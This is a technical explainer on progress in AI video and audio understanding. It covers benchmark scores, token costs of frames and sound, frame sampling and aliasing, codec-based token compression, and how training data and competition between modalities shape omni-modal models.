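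The team also divides each model's non-linear score by its accuracy to measure robustness, getting 74.7 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 40.4 percent for LLaVA-Video-7B. But if a model's answers were independent of one another, this ratio would be ¼ + ¾p, where p is its accuracy, so it would rise with accuracy anyway. That formula gives 74.6 and 43.0 percent for the two models. A higher ratio therefore mostly reflects higher accuracy, which the plain score already measures.

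In the chains of reasoning, a model earns no credit after its first mistake. If each step is worth a quarter of the credit, a model that answered each question independently with 66.1 percent accuracy would score about 39. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.0. Its mistakes came late in the chains more often than they would by chance, at least partly because the questions were designed to get harder. Here, too, there is little sign in the scores that the model got early steps wrong and then guessed the conclusion.

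The gap between models and people is still just as large. But it looks wider in the non-linear score mostly because that score stretches differences in accuracy, so the wider gap adds little evidence beyond the accuracy figures.

### Scores since April 2026

By November 2026, the best result on Video-MME-v2 had risen by almost 12 points. *SleuthVLM* (Wu, Gou et al., 2026) describes an agent built around Claude Opus 5.5 that searches a video's frames and timed transcript over many steps but does not receive the audio. The agent reached 77.8 percent accuracy and a non-linear score of 63.5. The paper lists Gemini 3.8 Flash, which answers after a single pass through the frames and audio, at 71.0 percent.

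| System | Accuracy | Share of Gemini 3 Pro's gap to experts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, single pass | 66.1 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, single pass | 71.0 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, run as an agent | 72.7 | 23% |
| Agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.8 | 41% |
| Human experts | 94.9 | 100% |

Each share is the rise above 66.1 divided by the original gap of 28.8 points. On the non-linear score, the Opus 5.5 agent reached 63.5, closing 34 percent of the gap between 49.4 and 90.7.

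The 41 percent figure reflects two changes. The model is newer and more capable, and it can take up to 50 steps to look again at whatever seems relevant, whereas Gemini 3 Pro saw the frames the testers had selected only once. An agent version of Gemini 3 Pro might have closed some of the gap in 2025. The human experts could watch a video as carefully as they liked, so the agent's conditions are closer to theirs in that respect.

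Scores also rose within a single product line tested by the same method. Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper relative of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 61.1 percent in the April paper. Piercy and colleagues later measured Gemini 3.6 Flash at 68.2 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 71.0. That 10-point rise took less than a year and closed 29 percent of the line's original gap to the experts. Alibaba's omni-modal line started lower and improved faster. Wu and colleagues list Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus at 47.9 percent and the later Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash at 65.0.

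These comparisons are still uncertain by several points. Wu and colleagues took most of the other systems' scores from published reports, which did not all use the same settings. The April paper gives Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus 44.3 percent with 64 frames, not 47.9. That 3.6-point difference is most of the 5-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the 17-point rise in the Qwen line is much more certain than that gap.

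### Comparing the pace with text and code

A point on a video test is not equivalent to a point on a text test, so comparing how fast scores have risen on each requires a common unit.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to nine benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons were mostly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

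METR also examined Video-MME, but did not calculate a horizon for video. The method only works if longer tasks are harder for models. In its simplest form, the model behind it is

ln(odds of success) = β · log₂(h/t)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also corrects for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If β is below 0.25 for most models on a benchmark, METR considers the link between length and difficulty too weak and leaves the benchmark out of the main analysis.

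In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy depended only weakly on video length. It fell from 81.7 percent on videos averaging 81 seconds to 67.4 percent on videos averaging 41 minutes. That is about five doublings in length, which gives a β of roughly 0.16. At that slope, accuracy would fall to 50 percent only on videos of about 1,000 minutes. This does not mean that a 2024 model could understand a 17-hour video about as well as a person.

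METR suggests two reasons. People can skip through a video, so its length is a poor guide to how long they need to answer a question about it. A question about a long video also does not necessarily require more steps than one about a short video. METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of length on accuracy by running GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a test that marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Even the length of those parts had little or no relation to accuracy. METR could not find data on how long people take to answer such questions.

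METR's current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is still based mainly on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It reports similar exponential trends at different levels in other fields, but these don't supply the missing measurement for video. No measurement supports a claim such as "video is two years behind code", although METR did find a similar lag for computer use.

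A cruder method is to track several benchmarks over the same months. The next table lists the highest score on each test in Qwen's table from early 2026 and in Kimi's table from July.

| Test | Task | Early 2026 | July 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, with subtitles | Questions about videos | 88.4 | 90.0 | 1.6 |
| MMVU | Expert-level questions about videos | 80.8 | 82.1 | 1.3 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions in text | 92.4 | 94.1 | 1.7 |
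| OSWorld-Verified | Using a computer | 66.3 | 85.0 | 18.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 and 2.1 | Programming tasks in a terminal | 59.3 | 88.8 | 29.5 |

In the table, scores on video questions barely changed while coding scores rose sharply. Scores on the science questions, which involve no video, changed just as little. Scores hardly changed on tests where models were already at around 90 percent, and rose sharply on tests with more room to improve. MMVU fits this pattern less well, since it had almost 20 points of room and gained only one. This is weak evidence of slower progress on video, especially because Kimi's table has no video scores for Google's models or Claude Fable 5, so the best result in July may have been higher. The versions of Terminal-Bench also differ, and the GPQA sets may not be identical.

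Video-MME-v2 left more room for improvement. The best single-pass Gemini model beat the previous record by 5 points, and the best agent beat it by almost 12. Scores rose more slowly than on the programming tests, and over a longer period. This is enough evidence to suspect a lag but not to estimate its size, because nobody knows whether the remaining video questions are as hard to get right as the remaining programming tasks.

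Text ability also raises video scores, which further complicates the comparison. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models and simple statistical methods could do on 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks without seeing any frames. On 35 of the benchmarks, the best score without frames was within five points of the score of a model given 32 frames, or higher. This was true of 19 percent of the benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34 percent of those released since. Scores on such benchmarks go up when language models learn more facts or get better at spotting the odd answer out, even if their vision doesn't improve.

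Better reasoning can also help a model use what it sees. Song and colleagues assembled 840 questions that could not be answered with their shortcuts. Models scored about 20 points higher on these questions when they had tools for inspecting the video than when they were given a fixed set of frames. The highest score on Video-MME-v2 also belongs to an agent. Its underlying model accepts only text and pictures, and it reads the soundtrack as a transcript. Part of the recent progress on video therefore comes from improvements in searching and reasoning that developers had already made for text and code.

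## How video and sound become tokens, and what that costs

By default, Google's Gemini models receive one frame for every second of video. A phone records about 30 frames per second, so the model doesn't receive roughly 97 percent of them. Developers leave these frames out because every frame uses tokens. Even at one frame per second, an hour of video takes about 30 times as many tokens as a transcript of an hour of speech. Sometimes the missing frames contain the answer to a question about the video, and researchers have tried several ways to recover what they show with fewer tokens than including every frame would take.

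### From frames to picture tokens

Most systems choose frames at equal intervals, regardless of their content. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (An, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open model with about eight billion parameters, reports that most models of that size reduce a clip to between 8 and 32 evenly spaced frames. When the number of frames is fixed, the gaps between them grow with the length of the video. Thirty-two frames are about 0.6 seconds apart in the 20-second kitchen clip, but almost two minutes apart in an hour-long video.

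The number of patches in each frame also affects how much computation a video needs. LLaVA-OneVision-2 divides a frame of 392 by 392 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 28 rows of 28, or 784 patches. After encoding them, it merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one token, leaving 196 tokens for the frame.

Both the resizing and the merging lose detail. If a system shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 392, a shard of glass 20 pixels across becomes about four pixels across, and the system then merges its patch with three others into one token. A model can keep more detail by using more tokens. Qwen3.5-Omni uses roughly 640 tokens for each second of high-definition video, including the sound, and its context window holds about 400 seconds.

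### From sound waves to sound tokens

A recording of sound is a long list of air-pressure measurements. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes how the model shortens it:

1. The system converts the recording to 16,000 measurements per second.
2. It computes the spectrogram. Each column covers a window of 25 milliseconds, or 400 measurements, and the windows overlap, so one second of sound becomes 100 columns.
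3. A few small network layers combine neighbouring columns until only a sixteenth as many remain, or 6.25 per second.
4. The transformer layers of the audio encoder turn these into the tokens that the language model receives.

At 150 words per minute, a speaker says 2.5 words per second, so this model uses about 2.5 sound tokens per word, compared with about 1.3 tokens per word for text. Other models use more. The previous version uses one token per 80 milliseconds (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025), twice this model's rate. The encoder in *OmniVinci* (2025) turns 30 seconds of sound into 750 vectors, or 25 per second, before any further compression.

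### Keeping pictures and sound in step

Omni-modal models arrange picture and sound tokens by time in a single sequence. *OmniSIFT* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni divides this sequence into two-second chunks, each containing the tokens for two frames followed by the sound tokens from the same two seconds. The kitchen clip would become ten chunks.

Each token also has a position, (t, h, w), for time, height and width. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) explains that picture tokens use all three numbers, while sound tokens advance only in time. Each attention layer rotates a token's search and match vectors by angles that depend on its position, so the match between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are in time and in the frame. The sound of a crash and a picture of shards from the same moment have matching times, even if many other tokens separate them in the sequence.

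This method worked less well for long videos. The Qwen Team found that tying positions to clock time left large gaps between the position numbers of successive frames, which weakened the model's ability to connect distant moments. The model also needed training examples at many frame rates. Qwen3.5-Omni therefore adds the time as ordinary text, which uses a few more tokens. Gemini also adds a timestamp every second. Timestamps show when each frame was taken, but the model still has to guess what happened between frames.

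### An hour of video in tokens

Google's developer guide, *Video Understanding*, gives rates of 66 tokens per frame at low resolution, 258 at high resolution, and 32 tokens for each second of sound. At one frame per second, an hour comes to:

low resolution: 3,600 × (66 + 32) = 352,800 tokens

high resolution: 3,600 × (258 + 32) = 1,044,000 tokens

An hour of speech at 150 words per minute is 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens as a transcript. The table compares these amounts, using Google Cloud's listed input prices from late November 2026. Google charges the same per token for text, pictures and sound on both models.

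| One hour of | Tokens | Compared with transcript | Gemini 4 Neon, $3 per million | Gemini 3.8 Flash, $0.75 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 12,000 | 1 | $0.04 | $0.01 |
| Sound only | 115,200 | 10 times | $0.35 | $0.09 |
| Video with sound, low resolution | 352,800 | 29 times | $1.06 | $0.26 |
| Video with sound, high resolution | 1,044,000 | 87 times | $3.13 | $0.78 |

The totals leave out timestamps, other metadata and the model's answer. The price for Gemini 3.8 Flash is introductory and doubles on January 1, 2027.

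Google's pages give slightly different rates. *Media resolution* lists 70 or 280 tokens per frame and 25 per second of sound for the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, which would make the hour 342,000 or 1,098,000 tokens. *Gemini 3 Flash*, by the GDELT Project, a group that monitors news around the world, reports that a 30-minute news broadcast used 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560 at high resolution. That is about 106 and 311 tokens per second, both within 12 percent of either set of official rates.

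One to three dollars per hour of video is little for a single recording, but it adds up for an archive. GDELT estimated that processing one television channel around the clock would cost $107.60 per day with Gemini 3 Pro at high resolution and $4.55 with Gemini 3 Flash at low resolution. Further questions about the same video can be much cheaper, because developers can store the processed tokens and reuse them. Google charges $0.15 per million stored tokens for Gemini 4 Neon, so rereading an hour of video at low resolution costs about five cents.

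The context window sets a firmer limit on how much video a model can process at once. According to Google, a window of a million tokens holds up to three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high resolution. The same window would hold more than 80 hours of transcribed speech.

### Delay, and why attention costs grow faster than length

Video also makes a model slower to respond. For the larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni, the Qwen Team calculated that a spoken reply would begin after 435 milliseconds with audio input and 651 milliseconds with video. With eight simultaneous requests, the delays rose to 955 and 1,980 milliseconds. For a single request, almost all the extra time goes into processing the input. The first token of text took 162 milliseconds with audio and 377 with video, while the component that produces speech then took about 55 milliseconds in both cases.

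As a recording gets longer, the computation for attention grows faster than the number of tokens, because attention compares each token with every earlier one. A sequence of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons in each layer. The 12,000-token transcript needs about 72 million, and the hour of low-resolution video, with 352,800 tokens, needs about 62 billion. The video has 29 times as many tokens as the transcript but needs 864 times as many comparisons. At high resolution, it needs more than 7,500 times as many.

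Total computation does not rise quite that fast, because each layer also does work on every token separately. The total is an + bn², where n is the number of tokens and a and b depend on the model's design. The first term dominates for short inputs, so doubling the length roughly doubles the computation. As inputs get very long, the second term dominates and doubling the length comes close to quadrupling the computation.

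Developers have found ways to reduce this computation. Many layers of Qwen3.5-Omni use a component called Gated Delta Net, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The Qwen Team says it makes long recordings faster to process. But a fixed-size summary can't hold everything, which is one reason designers combine such layers with ordinary attention.

Prices follow computing costs only loosely. Google Cloud charges twice as much per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once the input exceeds 200,000 tokens, a length that low-resolution video reaches after about 34 minutes, but it charges the same price per token for Gemini 4 Neon at any length.

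### What happens between frames

An event shorter than the gap between frames can fall entirely between two frames. If such an event lasts d seconds and the frames are g seconds apart, the chance that a frame captures it is d/g. Suppose the glass in the kitchen takes 0.2 seconds to hit the floor and shatter. At one frame per second, the model has a 20 percent chance of receiving a picture of the impact. Otherwise it gets one frame with a glass in someone's hand and another with shards on the floor. It can reasonably infer that the glass fell, but not whether it slipped, was thrown or struck the counter on the way down.

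Many events that matter are this short. In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) timed 609 key events in a sample of their test videos, and 87.7 percent lasted one second or less. They had looked for videos with brief events, so the share in ordinary footage is probably lower. Missing frames caused only some of the models' mistakes, because the models still made many when the frames they received contained enough evidence.

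Repeated motion can mislead a model in a different way. Suppose that someone skips rope at exactly two jumps per second. At one frame per second, the rope makes two full turns between frames and is back where it started each time. Every frame shows the same pose, as if the person were standing still with the rope frozen in the air. At slightly different speeds, the frames show a motion that never took place:

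| Real speed | Turns between frames | What frames taken once a second show |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 jumps per second | 2.0 | No motion |
| 2.1 jumps per second | 2.1 | One slow turn every 10 seconds |
| 1.9 jumps per second | 1.9 | One slow turn every 10 seconds, backwards |
| 2.5 jumps per second | 2.5 | The rope alternating between two positions |

Engineers call this aliasing, and it also makes wagon wheels in old films seem to turn slowly or backwards. To avoid it, the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. *EchoPrune* (2026) applies this standard rule, from the engineer Harry Nyquist, to video models. Two jumps per second require at least four frames per second, and in practice a little more, because four could show the rope at the same two points on every turn. The same rule applies to sound, so a recording with 16,000 measurements per second keeps pitches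 up to 8,000 hertz, which is enough for speech but loses the highest frequencies of breaking glass.

A model might still answer "about two jumps per second" from frames that show no motion, because people often skip at around that speed. In that case, the correct answer would come from the model's language prior.

### More frames or more detail

The simplest remedy is to send more frames. Google lets developers set the frame rate and recommends a higher one for fast action. At five frames per second and low resolution, each second takes 5 × 66 + 32 = 362 tokens. The 20-second kitchen clip would need 7,240 tokens, while an hour of video would need about 1.3 million, more than the whole context window. Developers can therefore easily raise the frame rate for short clips, but for long recordings they mostly have to keep the default of one frame per second, unless the model loads only selected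 parts.

Developers can fit more frames into the same number of tokens by reducing the detail in each one. *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* (Baddepudi, Yang and Lučić, 2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.7 percent on Video-MME at low resolution and 85.2 percent at the standard setting. Low resolution used about a third of the tokens and lost only half a point, although the small loss reflects what Video-MME tests more than video in general. Google recommends high resolution for dense text or small details, where low resolution would probably reduce accuracy much more.

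For lectures, where a slide may stay on screen for minutes, Google suggests sampling less than one frame per second. At one frame every five seconds, an hour of video takes about 163,000 tokens at low resolution. Sound accounts for more than two thirds of them, so lowering the frame rate further would save little.

### Merging and pruning tokens

Most of a frame usually looks like the frame before it. In the kitchen clip, the cupboards and walls stay the same for 20 seconds, yet the model processes new tokens for them in every frame. Researchers have therefore built many methods for removing repeated tokens. FrameFusion, one of the methods Meng and colleagues review, merges similar tokens in neighbouring frames and then deletes the tokens that seem least important.

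*EchoPrune* uses the savings to reduce aliasing. It starts with more frames than usual, then prunes the patches it can predict from an earlier frame. If two frames show nearly the same scene, it keeps most of the first and little of the second. The model can then receive more moments of the video without a longer token sequence.

*OmniEncoder* (2026) goes further and processes 25 frames per second together with the sound. Each time step has one sound token, one compact picture token and a set of detailed picture tokens. The system then reduces the detailed tokens to two frames per second, which shortens the sequence to the length Qwen2.5-Omni normally receives. This keeps the language model's computation manageable, but the encoder still has to process far more frames than usual.

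Pruning works badly when small differences matter. Frames of someone skipping rope look almost identical, so a method that removes similar tokens may delete the few that mark the start of each jump. An and colleagues count repeated motion among the cases where this kind of pruning is least reliable.

### Using the compressed video itself

Video files already record what changes between frames. Common compression formats such as H.264 store a complete picture only occasionally. They divide the frames in between into blocks and store a motion vector for each block, which points to similar content in another frame. They also store a residual, the difference that remains after moving the blocks. Motion vectors can describe most of the change as a glass falls. When it shatters, no earlier block resembles the shards, so the residual grows and the file needs more bytes for that moment.

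Some models turn this record into tokens. *CoPE-VideoLM* (2026) uses one small network to compress the motion vectors and another to compress the residuals, and gives the language model a few tokens for each in-between frame instead of a full set. *RESUME* (2026) starts with a complete picture and uses the same information to update a running description of the scene, producing eight tokens per update. At one frame per second, a million tokens cover about 15 hours of video with 16 updates per complete picture, or 6 hours with four. If every frame were encoded in full, they would cover about 1.4 hours. These figures measure how much video fits in the window, and a model may still miss things that the short updates leave out.

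Compression data can also help a system decide which ordinary picture tokens to keep or merge. *Video Codec-Guided Training-Free Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (2026) uses residuals to decide which tokens to protect within a frame, and motion vectors to find tokens to merge across frames. The method works with existing models without new training.

LLaVA-OneVision-2 applies a similar idea before the vision encoder. It adds up the bytes that the file uses for in-between frames and starts a new group of frames whenever the total reaches a quota, so groups are shorter where the video is busier. In one example, the system divided 448 frames into 13 groups. For each group, it keeps one complete picture and packs the patches with the most motion and the largest residuals into extra pictures. Each patch keeps its original time and place in the frame. The same encoder and language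 model also process ordinary frames.

An and colleagues tested one trained model with evenly spaced frames and with the compressed stream, at equal budgets. Its average score on three temporal grounding benchmarks was 35.5 with the frames and 45.2 with the stream, a gain of 9.7 points. The paper's abstract gives 9.7 points as the gain on JumpScore, the team's own test, but the detailed results show a larger gain there, from 37.9 to 55.2.

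JumpScore consists of 189 videos of people skipping rope, and the model has to list the start time of each jump. The median jump takes about 0.4 seconds. The next table compares results on JumpScore with those on Charades-STA, where the model has to find when a described action happens in a video.

| Budget, in frames | JumpScore, even frames | JumpScore, compressed stream | Charades-STA, even frames | Charades-STA, compressed stream |
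|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.5 | 39.4 | 17.4 | 42.4 |
| 16 | 36.7 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 51.0 |
| 64 | 39.9 | 71.3 | 53.5 | 50.1 |
| 128 | 45.4 | 74.9 | – | – |

Evenly spaced frames caught up on Charades-STA once there were enough of them, but fell further behind on JumpScore, probably because they were too far apart to follow the rope. At 2.5 jumps per second, Nyquist's rule requires at least five frames per second, but 128 frames spread over a one-minute clip provide only about two per second.

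The JumpScore results are weaker evidence of precise timing. The score averages results at three tolerances, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. When jumps are 0.4 seconds apart, every moment is within 0.2 seconds of the start of one, so the two looser tolerances would accept almost any list of evenly spaced times with roughly the right tempo. An and colleagues intended the score to penalise such lists, but mainly the strictest tolerance can do so. A high score is better evidence that the model found the tempo than that it timed every jump. The comparison between the two inputs is still fair because the same test was used for both.

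Training also explains part of LLaVA-OneVision-2's lead over other models. Its best JumpScore result was almost 45 points above that of Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model of similar size that scored 30.1. LLaVA-OneVision-2 was already about 15 points ahead when it used 128 evenly spaced frames instead of the compressed stream, so roughly a third of its lead did not depend on that stream.

The gains were much smaller on general questions about long videos, averaging 1.2 to 2.6 points on three benchmarks. On Video-MME-v2, the compressed stream helped with counting and the order of events, but evenly spaced frames worked better for following an object's path or predicting what would happen next. Selecting only the patches that change most can break up a continuous movement. It can also pick out the wrong part of the picture, because a flickering television may take more bytes to encode than a hand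 slipping a key into a pocket.

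## What models learn from, and why text came first

Cheaper tokens let a model take in more video, but they don't improve what the model learns from it. Text had two advantages as training material. Writers had already picked out what was worth saying, and software can check many answers in mathematics and programming. Recordings contain far more data, but much of it repeats, and very little comes with a question and a reliable answer.

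### Why an hour of video teaches less than its size suggests

A model learns little from data it can already predict. In information theory, the information in a series of frames is what the first frame contains plus what each later frame adds:

H(x₁, …, xₙ) = H(x₁) + H(x₂ | x₁) + … + H(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and each term after the first is the uncertainty left about a frame once all the earlier ones are known. In the kitchen clip, most of these terms are small because little changes from one frame to the next. Part of the remaining uncertainty is noise, such as flicker or the exact shape of each shard, which is hard to predict and rarely matters for answering a question about the clip.

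More video therefore helps less than one might expect. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes a Meta model that learns from video without captions. Increasing its training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised its average accuracy on six recognition tasks by 1.0 point. In a separate comparison, filtering a large YouTube collection for useful scenes added 1.4 points. Accuracy started at about 84 percent, which left limited room to improve, but filtering still helped at least as much as an elevenfold increase in quantity. The final training mix drew as often from 614 hours of short action clips as from the YouTube collection, which contained 1.6 million hours before filtering.

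Showing a model the same material again also has limited value. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, ran 268 training experiments with text, images and audio. They estimated that r passes over the same data are worth this many passes over new data:

φ(r) = 1 + R(1 − e^(−(r−1)/R))

R, which is higher when repeated data loses value more slowly, was 1.00 for images and 1.76 for audio. A second pass over the same images was worth 63 percent of a pass over new ones, a third 23 percent and a fifth 3 percent. For audio, a fifth pass was still worth 14 percent. Earlier research had found that models could train on the same text about four times with little loss, although the type of network in these experiments may account for part of the difference. The experiments did not include video, and similar frames are not exact repeats, but near-copies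 probably lose value quickly too.

Another advantage of text is that the training task closely resembles the way people use the model. A model that predicts the next word on a page of questions and answers is already learning to answer questions. Predicting the next frame of a kitchen video does not teach a model to say what happened in it, so the model also needs examples that connect pictures with words, usually captions.

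In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch at Meta and New York University to see what each kind of data contributes. Captioned images were essential for answering questions about pictures. Uncaptioned video also helped when the model was trained on visual questions too. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of visual questions and 80 billion tokens of uncaptioned video answered better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of visual questions alone.

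Captions leave out most of a scene, as the cascade's caption of the kitchen clip did, and even long captions by leading models do this. *WeMM-Video*, a November 2026 report on a family of models from the Chinese company Tencent, includes two tests that each have an ordinary version and a caption version. The caption version measures how well questions about a recording can be answered from the model's own description of it.

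| Model and test | Score from the recording | Score from the model's caption |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Daily-Omni | 82.4 | 51.8 |
| WeMM-Video-35B-A3B, Daily-Omni | 83.4 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WorldSense | 63.8 | 32.4 |
| WeMM-Video-35B-A3B, WorldSense | 62.7 | 36.6 |

The scores fell by 21 to 31 points. Captions written with the question in mind would probably lead to higher scores, but captions in training data are not written for specific questions either. A model that learns mainly from captions gets little practice with details they usually omit.

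### Answers that software can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries. For code, a program can run the model's solution against a set of tests. For mathematics, it can compare the final number with the known result, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. Once someone has written the problem and the check, the model can practise on it thousands of times without further human work. A model may find a way to pass weak tests without solving the problem, but the checks are mostly reliable and take few resources to run.

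The kitchen clip comes with no such check. To ask whether the person spoke before or after the glass fell, someone has to watch the clip, write the question and record the answer. Doing this carefully for Video-MME-v2 took about an hour of work per question. Training questions can be rougher than test questions, but a model needs far more of them.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score but give a weak reward. If a model answers a four-option question eight times by guessing, two answers will be correct on average, and the algorithm will reinforce whatever reasoning came before them, even if it had nothing to do with the video. The language prior makes this worse, because a good guess earns the same reward as an answer based on the video. A program that has to pass 20 different tests is much less likely to succeed by luck.

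Some video tasks have definite answers, such as who is speaking or when an event begins. But for open-ended tasks, such as explaining why someone sounded annoyed, developers usually need another model to judge the answer, and that model may misunderstand the recording too.

### How Tencent trained WeMM-Video

*WeMM-Video* describes in unusual detail how developers work around these shortages. Tencent built its largest model, WeMM-Video-35B-A3B, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model that could already process text, images and silent video. It added an audio encoder from Qwen2.5-Omni and a small network that turns each tenth of a second of sound into one token. "35B-A3B" means that the model has about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

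The training data came to about 1.2 trillion tokens. Joint audio-visual material made up 45.4 percent, or roughly 545 billion tokens. By task, captioning was the largest share, at 37.7 percent. The team had software write detailed captions that cover actions, speech and background sounds in order. They chose sports, video games and dance for fast movement, and films, interviews, short dramas and livestream shopping for sound.

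Pre-training had three stages:

1. The team trained only the small network that connects the audio encoder to the language model, using speech transcripts and descriptions of sounds. Everything else stayed fixed, so the untrained audio part could not damage existing skills.
2. They then trained the whole model except the vision encoder, which they considered good enough already, on a mixture of text, pictures, sound and video.
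3. They lengthened the context window and added long videos, long recordings and tasks that involve several videos.

Three stages of post-training followed:

1. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers and learns from how stronger "teacher" models would have responded. Outside models taught text and image tasks, while models from the same family helped preserve skills with sound.
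2. The model tended to repeat itself endlessly. The team collected examples of this and used preference training, which makes a good answer more probable relative to a bad one, to reduce it.
3. In reinforcement learning, the team left out problems that the model already solved reliably. Fixed rules scored tasks with definite answers. For open-ended tasks, the reward came from a scoring guide or from agreement with a teacher model.

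The shortage was most severe in reasoning that combines pictures and sound, for which the report describes checkable data as "naturally scarce in the wild". The team filled much of the gap with science and mathematics problems about images, together with worked-out reasoning, and added a selected set of audio-visual problems. They expected the model to transfer the reasoning it learned from images and text to video with sound.

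The next table compares WeMM-Video with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the Alibaba model that Tencent started from. In these tests, WeMM-Video writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Test | Gemini 3 Flash | WeMM-Video-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, with sound | 88.6 | 86.4 | – |
| Video-MME-v2, with sound | 63.2 | 54.9 | – |
| OmniReasoningBench, with sound | 52.4 | 45.4 | – |
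| Video-MME, silent | 86.4 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| Video-MME-v2, silent | 55.6 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| Video-Index, silent | 58.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash was ahead on 16 of the 17 general tests with sound, by an average of about five points over all 17. Its lead was much larger on Video-Index, whose makers had removed questions that models could answer through shortcuts. WeMM-Video did better than Gemini on five of seven captioning tests. It was therefore strongest on captioning, which made up the largest share of its training data, and weaker where checkable examples were scarce. This fits the explanation, but Google has not published Gemini 3 Flash's size or training data, so other differences between the models could produce the same pattern.

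After training on another 1.2 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from video with sound, the model was no better than Qwen3.6 at understanding video in these three silent tests. Tencent had kept the vision encoder fixed, and much of the training went into teaching the model to handle sound, so this was not a direct attempt to improve its vision. The model did learn to use sound, which raised its Video-MME-v2 score by almost 10 points over the silent version.

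Reasoning learned largely from text and images seemed to carry over to video. When WeMM-Video wrote out its reasoning, its score on Video-MME-v2 with sound rose from 47.5 to 54.9, and its score on SciVideoBench, a test of scientific videos, rose from 57.8 to 69.4. Its scores fell slightly on two of the other audio-visual tests, FutureOmni and JointAVBench.

### Competition between text, pictures and sound

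Tencent's model lost little of its ability with text when it learned to handle sound, at least with so much post-training devoted to preserving old skills. It scored 83.8 on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, compared with 86.0 for Qwen3.6, and 74.8 on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, compared with 78.9. But it improved at following instructions and was within a point of Qwen3.6 on several knowledge tests.

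Researchers call this problem competition between modalities. When the total amount of computation is fixed, using more of it on pictures leaves less for text. The modalities can also interfere with each other when a change to the parameters that improves predictions about pictures makes predictions about text worse.

Scaling studies measure both effects by training many small models and tracking their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. The standard formula is

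L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and α and β determine how quickly the other two terms shrink.

For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models on text and images. Ten times as much computation reduced the loss by about 11 percent, almost exactly the rate earlier researchers found for the text model GPT-3. Models that took in raw image patches did about as well as models with a separate vision encoder, and slightly better when both were trained with little computation. So adding an encoder to a language model, as most developers do, does not seem to be a serious disadvantage, at least for still images.

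Tong and colleagues tested whether training on real video interferes with learning text. A model trained on equal amounts of text and uncaptioned video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than one trained on the same text alone. Adding captioned images made its predictions worse, and the team suspected that the cause was the captions, which differ from ordinary writing, rather than the pictures. On a less familiar collection of text, all the mixtures did slightly worse than text alone. The team concluded that interference is "largely solvable", partly through mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many sub-networks and can learn to use different ones for words and pictures.

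*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on one image token for every ten text tokens needed 4.7 percent more computation to predict text as well as a text-only model. With three image tokens for every ten, it needed 16.9 percent more. Processing the images should have added 10 and 30 percent, so the text part of training needed about 5 and 10 percent less computation than it did for the text-only model. In these experiments, the images helped the model learn text a little, and the extra computation came from processing them.

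Khandelwal and colleagues found interference instead. They estimate that adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens. Their result may differ because their models also had to generate images. When the team analysed the two tasks separately, text helped models describe images but made them worse at generating images.

In these experiments, sharing a model with other modalities hurt audio the most. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and adding modalities leaves fewer effectively available to each one. For a modality that made up a tenth of the training data, the estimated share still available was 66 percent for text, 47 percent for images and 19 percent for audio. Images also interfered with audio more than with text. An omni-modal model may therefore need to be much larger than a text model to learn audio equally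 well, although the study used models of at most 12.6 billion parameters and no long videos.

A popular explanation for the lag is that vision needs more data than language. The table shows how much the optimal amount of training data grows, according to each study, when computation increases tenfold. I calculated these figures only from the exponents that the studies report.

| Study | Growth in text data | Growth in image data |
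|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | 3.0 times | 3.0 times |
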